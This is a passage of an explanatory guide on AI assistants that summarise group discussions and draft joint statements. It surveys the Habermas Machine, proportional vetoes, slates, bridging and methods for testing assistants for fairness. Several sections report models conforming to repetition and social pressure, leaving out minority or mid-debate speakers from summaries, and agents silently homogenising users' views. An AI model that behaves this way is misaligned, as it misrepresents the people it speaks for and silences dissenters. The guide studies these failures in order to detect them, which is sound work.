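Short quotations help even careful readers. In a follow-up by Najera and colleagues, a person and four models labelled 40 comments separately, then saw one another's labels with supporting quotations and could revise their own. The person had labelled a comment from a trainee dietitian who supported the stocking rule as being about the health of poorer people, but broadened the label after a quotation chosen by a model showed that the label was too narrow.

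### Letting participants correct the draft

The people who spoke are the best judges of whether a summary represents them, far more reliable than any automatic judge tested so far. They may also supply ideas that no model had. The human reader in the follow-up changed 21 of the 40 labels, and nine of the new labels matched nothing the reader or the models had suggested in the first round. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels but suggested nothing new. This evidence is only suggestive, because the follow-up had one human reader and did not measure which labels were better.

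If the assistant checks its draft summary by posting it in the group chat and asking whether everyone is happy with it, the receptionist has to object in front of her manager a second time. It works better to send each person privately the sentences that draw on their own remarks and ask whether the sentences are accurate. If someone doesn't reply, the assistant should record their sentences as "not confirmed".

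Members should be able to correct the summary of their own position but not of anyone else's. Shared editing, as in Microsoft's Facilitator, lets members add a point the summary missed, but it also lets a manager remove an awkward sentence. The assistant can let the manager reply beneath an objection while keeping the objector's wording, and it can save earlier versions so that people can see what was deleted. It should also finish the round of corrections before anyone acts on the decision, because a correction comes too late once the clinic has switched off the old software.

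In a large consultation, few people will check a long report, but many might answer one question about one sentence. The assistant could email each contributor the line that covers their comment and ask whether it is accurate, with buttons for "yes", "partly" and "no". Officials could then read the comments of everyone who answered "no", starting with those whose point appears nowhere else in the summary.

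## Drafting a joint statement that the minority can accept

Suppose the clinic's software supplier asks the staff for a signed statement of what they have agreed, and the assistant drafts "We have agreed to switch to the new software on the first of the month." The receptionist could accept a recap that listed her warning under unanswered questions, because a recap only reports who thinks what. This draft says "we", so by signing it she would commit herself to all of it, and the supplier would assume she had no reservations.

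Readers can't check a joint statement against the transcript as they can a summary, because the assistant may have written sentences that nobody said. The only real test of the statement is whether the people it represents accept it. This gives the drafter a reason to be vague, since people sign vague sentences more readily than precise ones.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine comes from Google DeepMind and takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question:

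1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and keeps the winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
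5. The members rank these four statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.
7. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does, the rule also counts indirect victories, such as A's victory over C when A beats B and B beats C. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this kind because a language model produces many near-identical statements, and these do not split the vote under it.

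Members never talk to each other. They write their opinions before seeing anyone else's, so nobody is in the position of the last student in Asch's experiment. The receptionist could mention the reminders without contradicting her manager aloud. But the group loses the chance to question her, and the system doesn't check facts.

### Preferred statements and less division

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after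 the researchers adjusted for length.

Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer than those of human mediators and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The machine's advantage over human mediators is therefore not evidence that it treats minorities better.

In the main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups held 1,047 discussions. They preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. To test whether people just prefer whatever they have worked on longer, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements. The system had produced some of these statements without seeing the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

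Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions also converged in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be private mediation in general rather than AI in particular.

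Less division can mean that the minority gave in. If the one dissenter in a group of five switches sides, the agreement score rises from 60 to 100. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would have made the minority grow more often, because a majority has more members to lose. But people reported their positions in individual surveys, so most of the change was probably sincere.

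The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, turning a minority view into a narrow majority, but views on Brexit did not change.

### More than a proportional share

To find out whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers had software place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Suppose the minority's average opinion is at 0 and the majority's is at 1. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, so a statement that weighted everyone equally would be at 0.71. The first statements were at exactly 0.71. The revised ones were at 0.64, giving the minority a weight of 36%. The margin of error for that weight runs from about 30% to 42%, so the extra weight could be small or considerable.

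Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so members of the minority criticise it and the revised statement moves closer to their views.

Giving the minority extra weight would make a summary misleading. For example, an official might read that a third of residents opposed a plan when only a quarter did. But everyone has to be able to sign a joint statement. The majority usually gets the conclusion it wanted, and the minority may need a condition or an acknowledgement before it can accept that conclusion. Majority members did not seem to mind the extra weight. The revised statements won two-thirds of the choices, so even if every minority member preferred them, about half of the majority must have too.

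A better reason for concern is that the extra weight goes to people who write effective critiques, who may not be the people with the most at stake. Someone who hates writing, or who has given up objecting, gets none of it. Another is that the measure records only how far a statement leans towards agreement, so a revision could register as moving towards the minority just by becoming vaguer. The measure would miss the receptionist's warning entirely, because she agreed with the date.

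A group can check for both problems by asking each dissenter to point to the sentence in the statement that gives their reason. If a dissenter can't find one, the statement has moved towards their side without including what they said.

### Letting people strike out the worst drafts

The 36% weight is an average over hundreds of groups, so it doesn't guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose the clinic has two drafts, one that sets the date and one that sets it only if someone checks the reminders. If the receptionist's four colleagues slightly prefer the first draft, it wins, however strongly she objects.

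In their other example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them much like a single candidate. The insult then wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

Chooi and colleagues propose giving each group of people a power of veto in proportion to its size. A group *T*, out of *n* people, can block a statement if all its members prefer a set of other statements *S* to it, where

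share of all statements in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

A group of 30% can therefore block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the statements to it. The insulted minority could block the insult, because it would prefer 99% of the statements. The statements that no group can block are called the proportional veto core. When the number of possible statements is unlimited, Chooi and colleagues add a small margin to the right-hand side, because otherwise every statement might be blocked.

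People can carry out the procedure without any mathematics. The assistant writes one more draft than there are people, and each person in turn strikes out the remaining draft they like least. The draft left at the end is the group's statement. With six drafts and five people, the receptionist can always prevent the draft they like least from becoming the statement. For a large population, software can pick people at random to strike out drafts, and the number of people needed does not depend on the size of the population.

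How useful the veto is depends on the drafts. If five of the clinic's six drafts ignore the reminders, the receptionist can strike out only one of those five, and a colleague who dislikes long statements may strike out the one she wanted. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs (2025)* similarly criticises methods that trust a model to write the best statement, because the model then determines which options exist. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for a range of characters. In those tests, statements written by a model to find common ground also did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population.

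The developer's instructions also affect what a model offers. Under the prompt in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a model must preserve fairness by summarising everyone's opinions and "respecting the decision of the majority". It must also include the substantive arguments from all valid opinions, so a minority's reasons can appear, but the majority still decides the conclusion. Members should be able to read such instructions before they agree to let the assistant draft anything, and they should be able to add their own drafts.

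### Vague statements that everyone can sign

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of a trade-off between a statement's broad appeal and its usefulness. They studied *Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers compared this process with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten of the site's debates. Two AI judges scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how easily someone could act on it and decided, for each user, whether it represented that user better than a statement written by a single model.

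The website's own method produced the most representative statements, winning 62% of one judge's comparisons and 93% of the other's. But its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable, while those from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were, giving them 26% and 87% of the comparisons, so it is unclear how much, if at all, being specific makes a statement less representative. No human rated any of the statements.

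Low and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Somebody may reject a statement that names a deadline or a person responsible. Everyone at the clinic would sign "We are committed to a safe transition", but that would do nothing for the patients on blood thinners. The receptionist needs a sentence such as "We will keep the old software running until the manager confirms that the new one sends reminders." An assistant could draft the specific version first and make it vaguer only if someone objects, so the group can see what it is giving up.

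### A short list in place of one statement

Sometimes no honest statement can satisfy everyone. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead have a model write a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Each statement represents an equal share of the people.

Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements. The method matches each person *i* to one statement on the slate, ω(*i*), so that every statement has *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. Let *u*ᵢ(α) be how well a statement α captures that person's view. The slate meets the guarantee, called balanced justified representation, if there is a way of matching people for which no group *S*, statement α and score θ satisfy all of these conditions:

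- The group is large enough to deserve a statement: |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*.
- Everyone in the group would give α a score of at least θ: *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ.
- Everyone in the group gives the statement they were matched to a lower score: *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ.

The statement α can be anything that somebody could write, whether or not anyone has proposed it.

With 100 people and five statements, *n*/*k* is 20. Suppose a council asks 100 residents about closing the high street to cars, and they hold four views. Each resident rates a statement of their own view 6 out of 6 and a statement of any other view 1. They would all rate a compromise 3.

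| View | Residents | Statements of this view | Residents left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street, because it is dangerous | 43 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep it open, because shops need the trade | 32 | 1 | 12 |
| Close it only if disabled drivers keep access | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the street alone and run more buses | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Fish and colleagues' process builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest score among the unmatched residents is as high as possible, and matches it to the 20 who score it highest. The first four rounds find two blocks of 20 who want the street closed for safety, one block who want it open and one block concerned about disabled drivers. The last 20 residents share no view, so the fifth statement is a compromise.

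If the council dropped the statement about disabled drivers, the slate would fail the test. Twenty people would each be matched to a statement they scored 3 or lower, although they would all give 6 to a statement the council could have included. The five people who want buses would be owed a statement only on a slate of at least 20, because 100/20 = 5. Whoever sets the slate's length should know that it determines the smallest group the slate protects.

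The guarantee is slightly weaker than "every block of 20 gets a statement", because it is broken only if every member of a large enough group loses out. If one of the 20 residents concerned about disabled drivers were equally happy with the statement about shops, the other 19 would be too few to be guaranteed a statement of their own.

Matching equal numbers of people to each statement also protects the majority. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each opinion would make the group look evenly split. The paper's version limits the total number of words and gives each group control of a share proportional to its size, so the nine get 90% of the words.

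One person's proportional share of a joint statement can still be enough to raise a concern. In a 50-word statement from the clinic's staff of five, the receptionist would get ten words. She could write, "Nobody has checked whether the new software sends blood-thinner reminders."

### Testing a slate on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion, a highly divisive subject in American politics. They asked 100 US residents for their views. GPT-4o then wrote candidate statements for clusters of people with similar views and predicted how each person would rate them. Such predictions differed from real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

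Three of the five statements on the final slate clearly favoured legal abortion and one clearly opposed it. The other expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the best overall fit. 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and simply asked it for five statements. With those statements, 78 people gave one of the same two ratings, and three felt less than "well" represented.

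The formal method did slightly better. The difference was clearer when the researchers looked for groups with grounds to complain, whose members would all have been better represented by the same statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the formal method's slate and nine for the simple one's. Both were well below the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, although the researchers could check only against the ten statements they had.

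Slates are most useful when a group has to describe its disagreement to someone else, as in a consultation response. A slate shows a council what its residents think, but the council still has to decide whether to close the street. A slate also wouldn't suit the clinic's supplier, who needs one answer about the date.

### Bridging, and what it does to one-sided views

A group can also build a joint text from comments that members wrote themselves. On Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan and elsewhere have used for policymaking, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike. Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, favour statements with high approval in every group, a method called bridging-based ranking.

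A simple bridging score multiplies the approval rates of the different camps. Suppose 80 people broadly support closing a street and 20 oppose it.

| Comment | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street now" | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| "Try it for six weekends first" | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |
| "Keep it open for the shops" | 5% | 95% | 23% | 0.05 |

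A headcount would rank immediate closure first, whereas bridging ranks the trial first but still puts the smaller camp's own comment last. Bridging therefore stops the majority from imposing its favourite by numbers alone, but it doesn't get the minority's distinctive views heard. This is a serious problem when only one camp has the relevant experience. If the 20 say that disabled customers can't reach the pharmacy on foot, the others may vote against the comment because they have never faced that difficulty themselves.

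Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, uses a more elaborate version. Users rate proposed notes as helpful or unhelpful, and the algorithm, which Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, fits this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the leanings of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the last term explains most of the ratings. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, is high only if people like it more than their leanings would predict, and X shows the note to everyone only if that score is high enough.

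Chooi and colleagues cite 2025 research by Slaughter and colleagues, who found that this approach reduced both engagement with misinformation and its spread. This is evidence that notes with support across camps are useful, but it doesn't cover the notes that X never showed, some of which may have been accurate but unpopular with one side. Chooi and colleagues add that bridging methods lack formal guarantees. They also say that Polis and Remesh consider only the groups their software has identified, whereas a proportional veto protects any group whose members agree.

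Bridging might still have helped the receptionist. If she had posted "Let's check the reminders before we switch", probably nobody would have voted against it. Bridging works well for finding points that people have overlooked but don't oppose, if enough of them see the comment and vote on it.

A model that drafts text from the bridging comments alone can leave out views that only one camp holds. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project on Remesh in which a model summarised the statements with the least disagreement, and the summary became part of the material for new policy proposals. Experts and participants later revised the proposals, and the public could vote on them, but the summary had already excluded any view held by one camp alone. Polis also produces a map of the opinion groups, so an organiser can easily publish what each camp believes alongside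 what they share, and give both to the drafter.

### Should a model speak for a group at all?

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be "kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They believe that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and that automating those parts would destroy that value. People with unequal power and deep moral disagreements also need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. Lazar and Manuali still see a use for models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

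In a 2026 position paper, Enríquez and colleagues argue for AI-supported deliberation, largely because the alternatives reach few people. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. A model can group thousands of opinions, prompt people to reflect and help with moderation, at little extra cost per participant. Yet they accept most of the objection. Citing Lazar and Manuali, they say models should stay at arm's length from formal decisions, and they want AI to support active citizens without replacing them.

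The disagreement is therefore about whether drafting a joint statement is part of the discussion or part of the decision. The Habermas Machine's developers treat it as part of the discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the machine's statements as meant for the people involved to approve. They also argue that a voting rule makes the system easier to inspect, because designers can see how much weight the rule gives each person and can change it to give minorities more influence.

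Approval is a weak safeguard if people can only choose between a model's drafts, particularly late in a long meeting. Fish and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard, in which participants would also vote on each other's statements. The group would adopt the model's slate only if none of those votes showed that the slate had failed a large enough group of participants. This also works for a single statement if any member can put a rival draft to the vote. When members can do that and can also refuse to sign, drafting looks much more like part of the discussion.

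Other critics object to aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's point that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured around reaching consensus. On this view, a system that searches for the statement with the most support may work against the free exchange it is supposed to help. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement", and that a group statement can contain several views. That is a good answer if the system does write such statements. But its training rewards endorsement, and a true sentence may lose support if people find it uncomfortable.

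*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine leaves out much of this, since its users never speak to each other. A group could restore some of it by meeting to discuss the draft before anyone signs.

It also matters how accurately the system predicts each person's ranking of the drafts. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may misread people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to express their views, which they compare to a confusing ballot. Even under a fair voting rule, someone who writes in non-standard English could lose influence before any human has seen a draft. Having members rank the final drafts themselves limits the damage, but they still can't choose a draft that the system has already discarded.

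The objection is strongest when agents replace people entirely, as they do on Habermolt. Agents there wrote more similar opinions when they relied on what they remembered about their users than when they first interviewed them on the subject. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Users could correct what their agents wrote, but only 8 of the 91 with agents hosted by the site ever did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but if silence counts as approval, a minority can lose its distinctive views without any of its members noticing. A joint statement should therefore require each person's active consent.

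Finally, using AI may change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,850 people in Germany. They were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen a system's output, so experience might change their minds. Until it does, an organiser who uses a model to draft a statement should offer another way to contribute, such as a human note-taker. Otherwise, people who distrust AI may become a minority whose views never reach the draft.

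## Testing an assistant before and during use

Before the clinic lets an assistant write its recaps, someone should test whether it would have kept the receptionist's warning. The easiest test is to give the model invented discussions and read its recaps, which takes a day or two and puts nobody at risk. A trial with real groups should come next, because an assistant that writes fair recaps can still change how people talk. The checks have to continue for as long as the clinic uses the assistant, since the supplier may update the model at any time.

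### Swap tests

A swap test keeps the arguments in a discussion the same and changes one fact about the people who make them. Conformity benchmarks do this with quiz answers, but a team should test the job its own assistant will do. For a recap, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Write a short discussion in which two people take opposite sides. Each gives one reason, in about the same number of words, and three others don't comment. Leave out job titles.
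2. Make copies that each give one side a single advantage. It speaks first, or three colleagues agree with it without adding a reason, or its speaker writes three times as much, or its speaker is the manager.
3. Make a second set of copies that gives the same advantages to the other side. This shows whether the model is following the advantage or just prefers one of the arguments.
4. Have the assistant write many recaps of each copy, and count how many correctly report the disadvantaged side's reason.

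The clinic could test the assistant with one factual question and one question of values. The factual question is whether the new software sends reminders. One person made a test booking and received no reminder, while another read in the supplier's brochure that the software sends them. The question of values is whether to open at seven in the morning. One person thinks this would suit patients who work, and another objects that staff with young children could not start so early. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

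| Advantage given to the other side | Factual question: recaps that report the failed test booking | Value question: recaps that report the childcare problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| Speaks first | 94% | 91% |
| Three colleagues agree, with no new reason | 82% | 63% |
| Writes three times as much, with no new reason | 85% | 72% |
| Is the manager | 88% | 70% |
| All four at once | 60% | 35% |

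In this example, the childcare problem is missing from 31 more recaps in every hundred when three colleagues agree with the other side. With 100 recaps of each copy, differences of less than about seven points could be chance, so the order of speaking has no clear effect. The last row matters most in practice, because a manager who speaks first, speaks at length and then gets everyone's support has all four advantages. A team should also write several disputes, since 100 recaps of one discussion show only how the model handles that discussion.

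Some changes in the output are correct. When three colleagues join a side, the recap should report more supporters. If the three had each made a test booking and received a reminder, the recap should include that new evidence. The test needs at least one copy of the discussion that adds new evidence, because otherwise an assistant that ignored everything people said would look fair.

### Repetition, outside sources and layout

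*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used a swap test on 13 open models. It gave them pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products, attributed the claims to different kinds of source, and presented every pair in both orders. It then compared the answers with those the models gave when no source was named. Most of the models favoured claims attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals.

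They also tested repetition, which the conformity experiments had left out. When two social media users both made a claim that contradicted a government source, the models' answers shifted by an average of 34 percentage points. When one user made the claim twice, the answers shifted by 30 points. Listing both users above a single copy of the claim shifted the answers by only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

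This result suggests that a dominant participant could sway an assistant by repeating a point. It is another reason to have software list each claim once, with the names of everyone who made it, before the model compares the claims. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. The experiment used older models and multiple-choice questions, so a team should also test its own assistant on a copy of the discussion in which one person makes the same point three times.

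Other studies suggest further copies to make. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source, particularly a lookup tool, than when the user believed it. An assistant that searches the web during meetings therefore needs a copy in which the opposing claim appears as a search result. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) varies the number of opponents and the length of their arguments separately, to distinguish the effects of the two.

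For value questions, *MillStone* (2025) varies the arguments instead of the people. Models answer questions on contentious issues after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. It may be reasonable for a model to change its answer when one side has more arguments, but the change is harder to justify when the model has read one argument and three people agreeing with it.

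How the software marks speakers can also matter. Yang and colleagues ran their tests with three formats, which separated each speaker's name from the message with the word "says", a colon or a pair of tags. A team should test the format its chat software produces.

### Checking summaries of real discussions

Invented discussions are tidy, so the next step is to run the assistant on old transcripts, with the speakers' permission, and check how it represents each person. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) did this for European Parliament debates by comparing each speech with everything the summary attributed to its speaker. Standard measures of summary quality don't check each speaker this way, and can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support.

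Summaries by the five models tested tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They were also less faithful to speakers of languages other than English and more accurate for left-of-centre parties. An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce these biases. Summarising each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal, and then combining the results did reduce the bias against the middle speakers, but the gaps between parties and languages remained.

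A small team can do this check by hand. Someone lists the points each person made in ten old meetings and ticks those that appear correctly in the recaps. The team then compares the share of points ticked for people who held a minority view with the share for everyone else. If there are too many transcripts to read, a model can tick the points, but a person should check a sample, since Zhu and colleagues found that general-purpose models agree only loosely with people about how well a summary represents them.

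### Four things to measure in a live trial

A live trial compares groups that have the assistant with groups that don't, and the groups should be assigned at random. Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes, participation and perceptions separately, because their participants praised the facilitators for inclusiveness although turn-taking had hardly changed. In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues, an AI facilitator raised the share of groups that chose the best candidate, but inequality in the number of words people wrote stayed about the same, so measuring only participation would have missed the improvement.

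| Question | What to measure in every group | What to report for minority members |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Turns, words and new facts from each person | Their share of each |
| Whose points did others take up? | The share of each person's points that others answered or used | Their share compared with other members' |
| What did the group decide? | Private votes before and after, and the final decision | How often they changed sides, and how often their objection changed the plan |
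| How did members feel? | Private ratings of safety and of being heard | Their own average, apart from the group's |

The team has to identify the minority before the discussion, by asking each person privately for an opinion, because afterwards some dissenters will have given in and will look like members of the majority. The team should record each person's rank separately, so that it doesn't confuse junior people with people who disagree.

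Averages over whole groups can hide harm to one person. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the relay lowered juniors' psychological safety by an estimated 1.4 points and left the three seniors' ratings nearly unchanged. Averaged over all four members, a drop of that size would appear as 0.35 points. Alsobay and colleagues averaged survey answers within each group of five. This is a sound way to compare groups, but a lone dissenter's answers count for only a fifth of the average.

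Testers can also learn from asking each person privately what the group decided. When Alsobay and colleagues did this, at least one member named a different city from the others in 27 of the 281 groups. Some may have given their own preference instead of the group's decision. In a workplace, an answer like that would show that someone had left the meeting without agreeing to, or noticing, what the recap listed as a decision.

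### Measuring participation with the Gini coefficient

The most common measure of participation inequality is the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to describe incomes. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one member of a large group does everything. For *n* people with *x*ᵢ turns each and an average of *x̄* turns, it is

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Suppose four people take 10, 6, 3 and 1 turns. The six differences between pairs are 4, 7, 9, 3, 5 and 2, which add up to 30. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 60. The average is 5 turns, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160, and G = 60/160 = 0.375.

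In a group of four, G cannot exceed 0.75, even if one person does all the talking. *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning* (2024) describes a correction for small groups, which multiplies G by *n*/(*n* − 1). In this example, the corrected G is 0.375 × 4/3 = 0.5. The corrected figure is better for comparing meetings of different sizes.

Another measure, the effective number of speakers, is easier to explain to colleagues. It is 1 divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares. With shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, it is 1/0.365, or about 2.7, so talk is as concentrated as if 2.7 people had spoken equally. That is fairly normal. In *Collaboration Signatures* (2026), which covers more than 26,000 recorded meetings, the median meeting had four speakers and the median effective number, based on speaking time, was 2.6.

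The Gini coefficient doesn't measure how much people talk in total, as *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) points out, so a meeting with 2,000 turns can score the same as one with 20. It also doesn't show who the quiet people are, so G would still be 0.375 if the manager took one turn and the receptionist ten.

### Equal turns and unequal influence

Suppose the assistant evens out the conversation so that all four people take five turns each, which brings G to 0. The manager and the receptionist each make five suggestions in their turns. Colleagues discuss four of the manager's suggestions and one of the receptionist's, so the rates of uptake are 80% and 20%. Counting turns doesn't show this difference.

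To measure uptake, someone lists the distinct points in the transcript and checks whether anyone responded to each one directly, whether anyone used it later, and whether it affected the decision or appeared in the recap. A response that rejects the point should count as uptake. If the manager had replied that the supplier tested the reminders last week, the receptionist would have been properly heard.

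Software can help with long transcripts by comparing the meaning of each remark with that of later ones. However, people discussing the same problem use similar language even when they are ignoring each other. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) therefore estimates how similar remarks would be anyway and subtracts that figure. If the receptionist's warning scores 0.60 for similarity with later messages and randomly chosen remarks score 0.55, only 0.05 counts as uptake. The method measures endorsement separately, straight after a remark, because a "good point" ten minutes later probably refers to something else.

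An older method needs only word counts. *Talk it up or play it down?* (2016), a study of US economic policy meetings, treats other people's repetition of a speaker's words as a sign of influence. To test whether hedging affects repetition, it compares a word from a hedged phrase with another word from the same speech that had previously been equally common. A team could similarly compare words that a junior member introduced with words that a senior member introduced.

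People need to check these measures, and even they find some judgements difficult. Córdova and colleagues hand-coded 3,655 messages, and two people independently coded 22% of the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two coders scored 0.79 on whether a message contributed specific information but only 0.66 on whether it expressed agreement with a choice. An assistant that records a consensus has to judge whether people agree with a choice, which is the harder of the two.

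The checks should cover groups with and without the assistant separately. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), a research assistant recounted the facts in members' messages from 15 simulated discussions that GPT-4o had already labelled. On average, the two counts differed by only 0.07 facts per group. But in the five discussions where a Mistral model played the members, GPT-4o had counted slightly too many facts in groups without a facilitator and too few in groups with one, which distorted the comparison by 1.17 facts. Five groups are too few to show how common such errors are, but an error of that size could hide a real improvement.

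### How many groups a trial needs

If every group meets both with and without the assistant, in random order, the team can compare each group with itself. Parisi and colleagues give the number of groups this requires:

G = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / *d*², rounded up

In this formula, G is the number of groups, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The effect size *d* is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For a 5% risk and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting an effect of 0.3 then requires (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.3² = 7.84/0.09 ≈ 87.1, or 88 groups, which is 440 people in groups of five. If different groups tested the two conditions, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 175 groups per condition.

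The trial also has to allow for people who leave, because one missing person can spoil a whole group's results. For the effects that Parisi and colleagues hoped to detect, the formula gives 86 groups in their first study and 264 in their second. They recruited enough people for both targets, but only 68 groups finished the first study and 225 the second. A team with similar losses would have to start with about 105 to 110 groups to end up with 88.

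A small pilot can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. If the true effect is 0.3 and the team tests 12 groups, it has only about an 18% chance of a statistically significant result, and about a 15% chance that the average difference will point in the wrong direction. The measured effect must be at least 0.57 to be significant, so any significant improvement would be at least 1.9 times the true effect. Testing four unrelated measures also raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%, so the team should choose its main measure before the trial starts.

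Few workplaces can run a trial with 88 groups, but a clinic can use a small pilot to find out whether the assistant interrupts, misnames or confuses people. It can rely on swap tests and other people's trials to check for other problems. A three-meeting pilot that everybody liked is not evidence that the assistant is safe for dissenters.

### Two open platforms

Researchers have released two free platforms for trials like these. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no programming. The experimenter builds a session from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a group chat and a vote, and can add an AI that talks to the whole group or to each person privately. In its first 12 months of public access, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. Parisi and colleagues ran their charity task on this platform.

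Deliberate Lab can sort people into groups by their survey answers, so a team could put exactly one opponent of a plan in every group. The experimenter can watch sessions live, replace someone who has left, pause an AI during a discussion and download the transcripts. Participants can appear under names such as "Anonymous Owl", which protects them but also removes signs of rank, so a trial about deference to managers would need to show job titles.

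Alsobay and colleagues built GRAIL, the Group-AI Interaction Laboratory, for the city task and released it with their data. Each person sees a private set of facts beside the group chat, and the software blocks copying and pasting, so people have to choose what to share. GRAIL suits hidden profile tasks best. Both platforms are built around text chat, so a team that holds spoken meetings would still need a trial with real speech.

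### Simulated participants

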